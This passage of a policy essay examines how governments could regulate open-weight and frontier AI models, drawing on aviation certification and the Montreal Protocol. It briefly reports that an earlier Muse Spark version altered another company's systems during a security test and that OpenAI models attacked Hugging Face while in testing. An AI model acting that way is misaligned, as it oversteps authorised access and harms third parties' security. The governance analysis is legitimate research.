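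A government can make licensing a condition of market access and bar foreign companies from selling unlicensed models to its citizens. This works if a company wants the sales. But an open-weight model can spread without being sold, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall it after release.

The American testing framework apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that this is a mistake. Meta, for instance, plans to publish the weights of a new version of its Muse Spark model. An earlier, closed version altered another company's systems during a security test, and MacCarthy thinks public weights are no reason to test the new version less thoroughly. The US government could require an American developer to complete that test before publishing the weights, when refusing permission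 would still keep them private.

A refusal comes too late to do the same for a model that a Chinese company has already published. MacCarthy argues that a ban would still be useful. Most people get open models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law covers all of these companies. Banned models would move to less visible parts of the internet, where ordinary businesses would not want to look for them. MacCarthy compares a ban to gun control, which improves public safety even though some criminals still get guns.

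The comparison works better for careless users than for determined attackers. A gun smuggler has to move every weapon across a border, but one person with a copy of a model can make a million more at almost no cost. An American ban would stop a Chicago hospital from renting the model and would inconvenience an amateur criminal, but it would barely affect a group abroad that already had the file. MacCarthy accepts that facilities and users outside American jurisdiction are the real difficulty and thinks Washington needs China's cooperation to solve it. He adds that requiring safety tests for models sold in the United States would give Washington more to bargain with.

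Others doubt that controls on models are worthwhile. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a dangerous ability or only makes some people look for it elsewhere. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls on governments to abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims and pay more attention to the firms that provide access to models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks controls can still work, but only if governments apply them at the right points. The best points are the chips a developer needs before publishing a model and the cloud services most users need afterwards. Controls on cloud services don't affect small models that run on a laptop.

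American law limits the choices further. The export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and that exemption probably covers published weights. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. It is also unsettled whether publishing weights counts as speech under the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include free speech protections in case it does.

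Open models create a similar gap in liability. Tran describes a company in Southeast Asia whose medical chatbot, built on an American open model, gives patients false information. The patients can sue the local company, but the law on the foreign developer's responsibility is unsettled. If the local company has to pay, it has a reason to test the model, choose a safer one or buy a version whose supplier shares the risk. If enough buyers are this cautious, even a developer in Hangzhou could have a commercial reason to make its models safer. Liability has no effect when the user is an anonymous criminal, because there is no local business to sue.

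### Customers, insurers and investors

Customers care most about harms they would suffer themselves. A bank may avoid a Chinese model because it fears for its data, or an American one because the US government might withdraw it. Neither choice gives a developer a reason to reduce the chance that criminals will misuse its model against someone else. The June episode even suggests that customers can discourage caution, if they respond to a safety-related suspension by moving to a supplier that no regulator can suspend.

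Insurers could help protect third parties, because they pay when a court holds a client liable. Some at Lloyd's of London have started to cover losses from AI errors such as false chatbot answers. But Tran points out that private insurance works best when harms are foreseeable and limited, which excludes the worst disasters. Insurers can also refuse to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers that use them have no reason to inspect a client's AI precautions.

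A foreign developer that expects no lawsuits doesn't need liability insurance, so insurers have more influence over possible victims. A company that insures a hospital against cyberattacks can demand better backups and faster repairs, whichever country's model the attackers use. This supports the case for resilience, although the hospital then pays for prevention instead of the developer.

Investors react to anything that threatens profits, including regulation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the government intervened, and Bove observes that the possibility of another shutdown could have hindered the sale. The need for capital gave Anthropic an extra reason to cooperate with Washington. Zhipu and MiniMax, which both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, also have shareholders, but those shareholders have no reason to worry about an attack with a Chinese model if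 it costs the developer nothing. Investors can't replace courts and regulators, because they mostly pass on the pressure that courts and regulators create.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a safety law it had supported only once the governor signed it. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, no disclosure rule was triggered because the models were still in testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

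OpenAI's conduct counts against the claim that companies facing Chinese competition will always resist safety rules. The company paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for a national law with mandatory standards and a way to pause development.

OpenAI may have had several motives. It needed to repair its reputation, and Hugging Face's chief executive had already called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks. It had also defined the incidents narrowly, so the new duty might not have burdened it much. A common rule would also apply to its American competitors, which matters if each company fears being the only one to slow down. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web said that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down and doubted that xAI would ever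 do so voluntarily.

OpenAI still took Chinese competition into account. Lehane warned of persistent attacks using open models, many of them Chinese, and said that defenders would need "really superior models" to stop them. OpenAI was asking for rules on how it developed its models while arguing that it had to stay ahead. These positions are compatible if the rules cause little delay, but the request does not show that OpenAI would accept a rule that made it lose its lead.

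Antitrust law is another obstacle for companies that want to slow down together. Public statements in favour of slower development are weak evidence of an illegal agreement. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that plaintiffs need facts suggesting that competitors agreed, and that similar behaviour is not enough. But if companies did agree to delay their models, good intentions might not be a defence. In 1978 the court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The court reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, and that an industry could not decide for itself that competition was dangerous.

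Companies take much less legal risk when they ask a government to impose the delay than when they agree on it among themselves, because American antitrust law generally protects attempts to influence legislation. OpenAI can lobby California for a stricter SB 53, but it takes a legal risk if it privately agrees with Google on the same precautions. Even a lawful agreement among American companies would leave them facing the same foreign competition as a national law would, and the agreement would have no regulator to enforce it.

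The table compares what each kind of pressure can do to developers at home and abroad.

| Source of pressure | Home developer | Foreign developer with local sales | Foreign open-weight model with no local seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Victims can claim up to the value of its assets | Victims can claim its local assets and, in the EU, sue its importer or representative | Victims can sue local businesses that use the model, but rarely its developer |
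| Licensing | The government can delay or stop a release | The government can keep the product off the local market | The government can ban local hosting but can't recall copies |
| Customers | They can leave over risks to themselves | They can leave over risks to themselves | Businesses can avoid the model, but attackers won't |
| Insurers | They can charge more for careless conduct if the developer buys cover | They can do the same if the law makes it buy cover | They can demand better security from users and possible victims |
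| Investors | They can mark it down for lawsuits and shutdowns | They can mark it down for losing the market | They have little reason to react unless the harm costs the developer money |

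## Aviation safety and the proposal to certify countries for AI

A licensing law lets a government keep an unsafe foreign product off its own market. In civil aviation, governments use the same power against whole countries, and can refuse entry to airlines from a country that supervises them badly. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar system for AI, which they call jurisdictional certification. An international body would certify a state's system of regulation rather than individual companies or models.

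### How aviation works without a world regulator

In late 1944 more than 50 governments met in Chicago to agree on rules for international flights. Their treaty, the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), is usually called the Chicago Convention. It recognizes each state's complete sovereignty over its airspace, so a foreign airline needs that state's permission to run scheduled flights there. The treaty also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency with 193 member states.

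ICAO sets minimum standards in areas such as pilot licensing, aircraft maintenance and air traffic control. Its council of 36 states adopts each standard by a two-thirds vote, and governments then write it into their own laws. A government that can't or won't comply has to tell ICAO how its rules differ from the standard. ICAO itself doesn't license pilots, certify aircraft or fine airlines.

The country where an aircraft is registered certifies that the aircraft is fit to fly and makes sure its crew have valid licences. Other ICAO members must accept these certificates and licences if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. A Brazilian crew therefore doesn't have to pass American exams before landing in Chicago. Trager and colleagues note that China's aviation law contains the same condition.

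The system began without the Soviet Union, which stayed away from the Chicago conference and joined ICAO only in 1970. By then Soviet and American airlines had been flying between Moscow and New York for two years under a separate agreement. Both governments wanted the flights, and neither had to give up anything important to get them.

For decades ICAO had no regular way to check whether governments applied its standards. It began its present audit programme in 1999 and has since collected data from 187 states, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). The auditors examine governments rather than airlines, reviewing each state's laws, inspector training and record of fixing known problems. They then calculate the percentage of their questions that the state answered satisfactorily.

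The world average reached 69% in 2025, according to ICAO. The most common weaknesses were leaving known safety problems unresolved, employing too few qualified staff and inspecting too little. ICAO reported that accident investigation had the lowest average of any subject from 2022 to 2024, at 56.05%. But a country with a middling score isn't necessarily dangerous to fly in. New Zealand scored 70.05% in its latest audit, and the auditors found no significant safety issues, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026).

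Audits are slow and depend on cooperation. ICAO carried out 97 audits, checks and workshops from 2022 to 2024 and postponed ten more at the states' request. At that pace it would need about six years to reach every member once. In 2025 it identified 2,862 shortcomings and closed only 985.

### Access to foreign airports as the penalty

Governments enforce ICAO's standards by controlling access to their own airports. In 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then began to assess whether foreign aviation authorities met ICAO's standards. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* covers countries whose airlines fly to the United States or sell seats jointly with US airlines.

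A country that meets the standards is in Category 1, and one that doesn't is in Category 2. FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* explains that airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States under closer surveillance but can't add or change services, and those that don't yet fly there can't start. Both groups can still offer new flights if they hire the aircraft and crew from an airline that a competent authority supervises.

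Mexico is trying to avoid a repeat of its 2021 downgrade, which stopped its airlines from adding American routes until it regained Category 1 in 2023. In August 2026 El Financiero's *EU evalúa de nuevo a la AFAC* (2026) reported that budget cuts and a shortage of qualified staff had revived fears of another downgrade. American auditors found 21 gaps in Mexico's oversight and gave it until December to fix them, according to The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026). Mexico decided to give its aviation authority more money and 100 new employees, the trade site airliners.de reported in *FAA-Herabstufung*. Washington has no legal power over Mexico's budget, but it could block new routes for Mexican airlines if underfunding left the country's oversight inadequate.

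The European Union publishes a list of airlines that it bans or restricts. In June 2026 it banned 154 airlines, 126 of them because authorities in 16 countries supervised them inadequately, according to a Commission statement in Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*. That month the EU took all Kyrgyz airlines off the list. Kyrgyzstan, a small country with much to gain from access, had needed 20 years to satisfy the EU. It had suspended the operating certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, to get the ban lifted, as ch-aviation reports.

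Passengers add to the pressure. In a survey cited in the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), only 8% of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline. Market discipline works better in aviation than against the misuse of AI, because passengers would themselves be harmed in a crash.

Flying is very safe, although deaths vary a lot from year to year. The table gives figures for scheduled commercial flights from ICAO (2025) and the agency's 2026 report.

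| Year | Accidents | Accidents per million departures | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 66 | 1.87 | 72 |
| 2024 | 95 | 2.56 | 296 |
| 2025 | 85 | 2.2 | 387 |

Only four of the accidents in 2025 were fatal, in 38 million flights, and one of them killed 260 people. Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers grew many thousandfold. They take this as a sign that a similar system is feasible for AI. The figures don't show how much of the improvement was due to ICAO, because jet engines, radar and flight simulators also made flying safer over the same period.

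### Military aircraft

The Chicago Convention applies only to civil aircraft, not to those used by the military, customs and police, though governments must have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they regulate these other aircraft. States could agree on airline safety partly because they left out the aircraft they might use against one another.

The exclusion doesn't keep passengers safe from military action. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people, ICAO's members added a ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine, killing 298. ICAO's council held Russia responsible in May 2025. Russia rejected the decision, and ICAO cannot force it to pay compensation.

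### The 737 MAX and trust in the lead regulator

Governments accept one another's certificates only while they trust the regulators who issue them. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, and other authorities relied heavily on its work. One of the aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both cases a sensor gave false readings, and flight control software responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The FAA had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees. Boeing had also failed to tell the FAA officials responsible for pilot training that it had made the software more powerful.

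China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the EU did so a day later, while the FAA still insisted that it had no basis for a grounding. The FAA reversed its position on 13 March, three days after the crash, when most other large markets had already closed to the aircraft. Nobody had the authority to overrule the FAA, but each government could still protect its own airspace.

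Regulators from China, the EU and seven other countries then joined American officials in reviewing how the FAA had certified the 737 MAX. This was remarkably open for rivals, but it didn't restore the old trust. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, while the EU did its own assessment and added conditions before clearing it in January 2021. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it only in January 2023. Trade disputes with Washington may have contributed to the Chinese delay, but outsiders can't easily tell how much was due to them and how much to caution.

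The case exposes a weakness in certifying countries. The United States had scored well above average in ICAO's audits, yet its system approved a dangerous product. An AI certificate for the United States or China would likewise be weak evidence that its regulator had judged a particular model correctly, so other governments would need to keep the power to block that model.

### Russia keeps leased aircraft

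After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU ordered leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines. The airlines had more than 400 foreign-owned aircraft, many of them registered in Bermuda or Ireland. Bermuda suspended its airworthiness certificates because it could no longer check that the aircraft were safe. On 14 March President Putin signed a law that let airlines put the aircraft on Russia's register and keep flying them. The Chicago Convention doesn't allow an aircraft to be validly registered in two states at once.

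Other governments responded mainly by restricting access. ICAO issued a formal warning about Russia's safety oversight, and the EU added 21 Russian airlines to its air safety list. Russia lost its seat on ICAO's council in October 2022 and failed to win it back in 2025. Even China, which had not joined the sanctions, reportedly refused entry to the re-registered aircraft.

These penalties limited where Russia could use the aircraft but didn't make it return them. Russian airlines kept flying them on domestic routes, where there was enough demand to keep most of the fleet in use. Russia had complied with aviation rules for decades while it wanted foreign flights and parts, but it had less reason to comply once the war had already cut off much of its access to them.

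### The International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues proposed that governments set up an International AI Organization (IAIO) to agree on minimum standards and check whether each state's regulator enforces them. They focused on frontier models built outside military and intelligence programmes, because private companies build most advanced models and arms control tends to be slow and often fails.

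Each country would still regulate its own companies. Trager and colleagues sketch a standard with three kinds of licence:

- Developers would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. They would have to describe the project to the regulator in advance and have its risks evaluated by their own staff or outsiders.
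- Companies that train large models would need a separate licence, which would depend on their security and their record of following the rules.
- Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence. They could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to account for the chips they bought.

The numbers were examples, and Trager and colleagues expected the first threshold to change as developers learned to do more with less computing power. Poorer states could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, so they would not need to build an expensive agency. These states would still impose any penalties.

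The arrangement would also protect trade secrets better than a central inspectorate. American officials would inspect American laboratories and Chinese officials Chinese ones, while the IAIO examined the two regulators. Some secrets might still leak, because a regulator may have to justify a new standard by explaining how a new training method works. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets only a few employees see intelligence from member states and makes staff sign confidentiality agreements. They admit that leading states would still sometimes refuse to share what they know.

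### Trade restrictions as the penalty

Members would enforce the standards through their own trade laws. They would refuse imports of relevant products if any AI in the supply chain came from an uncertified jurisdiction. They could also refuse to sell advanced chips and other inputs to such jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues argue that the safety and national security exceptions in World Trade Organization rules would permit this.

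A government that imposes trade penalties on another loses business, so it would prefer that someone else impose them. Trager and colleagues therefore propose making enforcement a condition of certification. For example, Japan could lose its own certificate if it kept buying AI products from an uncertified state. Members would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, rather than to enforce them as under most treaties.

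If a medium-sized country built AI models but refused to license its developers, the IAIO would deny it a certificate, and its developers could no longer sell to companies or consumers in member states. The country's other exporters could lose sales too. For example, a carmaker that had designed its brakes with a local model could not sell the cars to members, so it would have good reason to switch to a model from a certified country. Local developers would then lose customers at home as well as abroad. If members also stopped selling chips to the country, its data centres would gradually fall behind.

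The pressure on the country would come from its own carmakers and AI companies, which would want their markets back. No inspector would enter the country against its will, and nobody would order its government to change the law. The government could pass the required law, perhaps with the IAIO's help, and then apply for a certificate. Mexico and Kyrgyzstan responded to similar pressure in aviation.

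Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major players could start the system and use these trade rules to draw in the rest. Whether a country joins depends on what it would lose outside. Let V be the value of its AI-related exports, m the share that goes to members, K its loss from the chip restrictions and C the cost of meeting the standards, including any technological lead it expects to give up. It gains by joining when

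mV + K > C

The figures below are illustrative.

| Country | Exports lost (m × V) | Loss from chip limits (K) | Cost of joining (C) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized exporter | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 3 | 4 | Joins |
| The same exporter after a large member leaves | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0 | 4 | Leaves |
| Great power with its own chips | 0.4 × 30 = 12 | 2 | 25 | Stays out |

In the second row, the departing member's market is no longer part of the system, and that member offers to sell chips to anyone. The exporter now loses little by leaving too. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets might set off such a cascade of departures, and that the system might then survive only in a weaker form, if at all.

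### A great power that stays out

The last row contains the main objection to the proposal. China makes its own AI chips, though not the best ones, and has a huge domestic market. It also can't lose access to America's most advanced chips by staying out, because the United States already bans their sale to China. Washington could instead offer the chips as a reward for joining, but it restricts them partly for military reasons, and a certificate for civilian regulation would not remove those. Trager and colleagues themselves expected certification to be necessary for such exports but not sufficient.

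An American refusal would be even harder to overcome. The other members would have to stop buying products made with American AI, which would include much of the world's software. Few governments would do that to enforce a safety standard. The aviation threat works on Mexico because Mexico needs the American market more than the United States needs Mexican airlines.

Trager and colleagues recognize that the great powers' interests conflict more over AI than over aviation. Some governments might use the IAIO's monitoring to learn about a rival's best companies, and the rival would try to stop them. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, or starting with a smaller club of friendly states. A club could start sooner and share information more freely, but it would exclude the most important rival.

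The proposal, published about two months before the Bletchley summit, called for a global summit to start the process and for governments to settle the organization's structure within six months. No group of states has since created a body with these powers. The mutual recognition proposed in the United Nations University essay would be milder, because it would reward countries with good regulators without threatening the others with a trade ban.

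### How far the comparison with aviation holds

The division of labour between ICAO and national regulators would suit AI well. Governments would keep control of their own companies, the international body would need little secret information, and each country could adapt the standards to its own legal system. Rival states already accept this arrangement in aviation. China and the United States both belong to ICAO, and Chinese officials helped review the 737 MAX.

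Aviation's penalty is harder to copy for AI. An airliner carries its registration on its fuselage and has to land at an airport, where officials can turn it away. A customs officer can't tell which model helped design a brake or write a medical scanner's software, so members would have to rely on companies' records. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. A trade ban also wouldn't stop criminals from downloading an open-weight model from an uncertified country.

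Accidents are also easier to detect in aviation than in AI. A crash leaves wreckage, flight recorders and a list of victims, and investigators usually find the cause. Regulators can then write rules to prevent similar crashes. People harmed by AI may not know that a model was involved, and only the developer may notice a near miss during testing. An IAIO could help by making certified states require incident reports. Without these reports, its auditors could check that a regulator existed but not whether it was preventing harm.

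AI also changes faster than aviation. ICAO can take years between audits because airliners stay in service for decades and their designs change slowly. AI developers release new models every few months, so a regulator that passed its audit could soon be out of date. The IAIO would need to update its standards much faster than ICAO and check continuously that members met them.

Most importantly, governments have different incentives with the two technologies. Airlines need access to foreign airports, and a country gains no power over its rivals by letting its aircraft crash, whereas a country that skips AI safety tests may hope to reach a decisive capability first. Airline safety rules barely reduce a government's military strength, but AI rules could, because the same frontier model can serve a hospital and an army. Excluding military AI would therefore leave a larger gap than excluding military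 aircraft, since a government could move its most advanced project into a defence ministry and out of the IAIO's reach.

Certification would still be useful against regulatory arbitrage. A developer that moved to a country with no AI rules would lose its customers in member states and perhaps its supply of chips, so small countries would gain little by advertising themselves as havens. This pressure could work on most governments, because they depend on foreign markets and hardware. It could not force the United States or China to regulate, and the trade penalties would be strong enough to keep other countries in compliance only if at least one of the two, preferably both, joined.

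## The ozone treaty and agreements that enforce themselves

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, also relies on trade penalties. Optimists about AI governance cite it because the United States, the Soviet Union and China all joined.

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would drift upwards and release chlorine that destroys ozone. CFCs stay in the air for decades and spread around the world, so a tonne released in Hangzhou does as much damage over Illinois as a tonne released in Chicago. In 1985 British scientists reported that more than a third of the ozone above their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring.

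### How the Montreal Protocol works

Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) on 16 September of that year. The original text required industrial countries to freeze their production and consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve them by 1999. It defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so governments could calculate it from the records of a few factories and ports, without measuring leaks from millions of refrigerators.

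Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could wait ten years before making the same cuts. In 1990 members agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund, through which richer states pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund for the next three years, just over half of it new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty.

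Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these bans by showing that it met the treaty's targets. Taiwan, which could not join because the United Nations doesn't recognize it as a state, followed the rules to protect its exports.

Members can speed up the cuts without a new treaty. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt a faster schedule, which binds every member without ratification at home. They used this procedure in 1990 to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 to bring the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Adding a new group of chemicals is harder because each country must ratify an amendment. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and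 do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all of the amendment's members have met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and its members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. According to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the 2022 scientific assessment, the latest published in full, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes newer research suggesting that recovery could come up to a decade later, partly because of leaks of chemicals that factories are still allowed to use as raw materials.

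The Antarctic ozone hole varies with the weather. WMO (2026) found that the peak loss of ozone in 2025 was more than 25% below the average for 1990 to 2010. In 2026 the hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat reports that scientists attribute the large hole to unusually strong polar winds and still think the ozone layer is recovering.

### Why the United States gained from cutting CFCs alone

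In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared what Americans would gain from the treaty with what they would gain if only the United States made the cuts. Its estimates are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| All members cut | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

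Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century, so the totals depend heavily on forecasts and on the value the EPA put on a life. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefit of acting alone by a factor of fifty, the true benefit would have been $27 billion, still more than the cost. The White House Council of Economic Advisers had reached a similar conclusion while diplomats were still negotiating.

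Unlike the states in the prisoner's dilemma, the United States was better off cutting CFCs whatever others did. It still had a strong reason to want other countries to cut them too, because acting alone would mostly have delayed the ozone loss. The EPA expected the world to lose 50% of its ozone by 2100 with no controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and about 1% under the treaty.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty changed behaviour. Other economists have concluded that it only recorded cuts rich countries would have made anyway, because they benefited from them. The treaty's effect is clearest in developing countries. India was planning to produce and use more CFCs and at first refused to join, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris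 Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer countries had promised to pay.

### Barrett's theory of self-enforcing agreements

No court can force a country to stay in a treaty. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) asked which treaties can survive without that kind of enforcement. A treaty is stable only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

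A simple example shows how demanding this is. Suppose that 100 countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 3.5, and that each cut is worth 1 to every country, including the one that makes it. If all of them cut, each has a net gain of 96.5. But a country that cuts alone loses 2.5, so without an agreement no country does.

A treaty with four members is stable. Each member gets 4 in benefits at a cost of 3.5. If one left, the other three would be paying 3.5 for benefits of 3, so they would stop cutting pollution too, and the country that left would lose its gain of 0.5. No other country wants to join, because an outsider gets 4 for free, while a fifth member would get 5 and pay 3.5, leaving 1.5. Only four countries out of 100 cut their pollution, and nearly all of the possible gain is lost.

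Barrett found that, in general, a treaty of this kind can attract many members only when cooperation adds little to what they would do separately. He also modelled a treaty as a game that countries play repeatedly, in which members can punish a cheat by polluting more themselves. This doesn't help much, because the punishment also hurts the countries imposing it. They are tempted to forgive the cheat and start again, and a country that expects this has little to fear from cheating.

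The Montreal Protocol did better because its trade limits changed what a country got by staying out. Suppose a country trades refrigerators and similar goods with 100 others, and its trade with each is worth $1 million a year. Joining costs it $40 million a year, after subtracting what its own people gain from its cuts. The country loses its trade with members if it stays out, or with non-members if it joins.

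| Other countries that have joined | Loss from staying out | Loss from joining | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $40 million | $40 million + $60 million = $100 million | Stay out |
| 60 | $60 million | $40 million + $40 million = $80 million | Stay out |
| 80 | $80 million | $40 million + $20 million = $60 million | Join |
| 100 | $100 million | $40 million | Join |

The country does better by joining once more than 70 others have joined. It benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not it joins, so those cuts don't affect its choice. If the fund pays $20 million of its costs, the threshold falls to 60. If every country faces the same numbers, the outcomes where nobody joins and where everybody joins are both stable, so the hard part is getting the first large group to join.

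The ozone treaty's drafters delayed its start until at least 11 countries with two thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it, so most of the market was already covered when the trade limits began. South Korea, which exported electronics and appliances, joined in 1992.

The threat to restrict trade with non-members was also believable, although trade penalties usually hurt the countries that impose them. Members would have been worse off without the restrictions, because CFC factories could have moved to non-member countries and sold their products back to members. Members would then have lost the business without protecting the ozone layer.

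### Why climate treaties have been weaker

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 copied parts of this design, such as setting targets for rich countries first, but had no comparable trade limits. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but it could avoid this by refusing a target for that period or leaving the treaty. The United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada withdrew in 2011, when its emissions were far above its target.

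Countries had less incentive to cut greenhouse gases than to phase out CFCs. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the law professor Cass Sunstein compared the EPA's ozone figures with an estimate that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. That estimate is old and probably understates the damage from climate change, but nobody in Washington had a figure like the EPA's to show that the United States would gain by acting alone. The whole economy also depended on fossil fuels, while CFCs were a small product even for the companies that made them. The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided the enforcement problem by letting each government set its own target, and the United States has left it twice.

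The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, by Barrett and his co-authors, recommends separate agreements for narrow but important industries, each backed by trade measures. Its other successful example is the treaty on pollution from ships, which governments can enforce against vessels that want to use their ports. By the same reasoning, an agreement on one traded input, such as advanced chips or synthetic DNA, has a better chance than a treaty on AI in general.

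### DuPont and the substitutes

DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised to stop if science showed that they endangered health. It looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but shelved most of the work around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it endorsed international limits. In early March 1988 it told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont said it would phase out CFCs completely.

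Historians disagree about whether DuPont led governments or followed them. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont saw a commercial opportunity in restricting CFCs. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits. Substitutes would sell for more, and DuPont was well placed to make them. A worldwide limit would also bind its European competitors, which American regulation could not do.

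Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more weight to the threat of regulation. Once they faced a deadline, companies that used CFCs developed many of the best alternatives. Electronics manufacturers, for example, had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent. Some switched to water and others changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning, and DuPont earned nothing from either change.

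The dates support Parson's account of how the change began, since DuPont dropped its research when the threat of regulation faded and resumed it when the threat returned. Maxwell and Briscoe better explain what came next. A company that expects a rule has good reason to want its competitors to face the same rule, and DuPont's backing made it easier for the US government to win domestic support for the treaty. OpenAI may have had a similar motive when it asked California for a stricter law.

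### Catching illegal CFC-11

By 2010 every member was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. Old foam still leaks it, but the leaks should shrink. Scientists measure the gas at stations far from any factory and can estimate the world's emissions from how quickly its concentration falls.

Stephen Montzka and colleagues found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year (give or take 5,000), or 25%. Changes in air circulation might have accounted for up to half of that increase. The rest suggested new production that no government had reported.

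To find the source, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. CFC-11 levels there jumped when the wind came from certain directions, and the researchers used weather models to trace where the polluted air had been. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) reported that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with an uncertainty of 3,000 tonnes. This increase made up at least 40% to 60% of the global rise, and most of it came from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Much of the world had no station close enough to show where the rest of the global rise came from.

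The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies admitted using CFC-11 to make foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Chinese authorities inspected foam manufacturers, closed illegal plants and promised better monitoring.

Two studies in 2021 measured the result. Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–2012 average. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that eastern China's emissions fell to 5,000 tonnes in 2019, which was 10,000 tonnes below their annual level in 2014–2017 and lower than before the rise.

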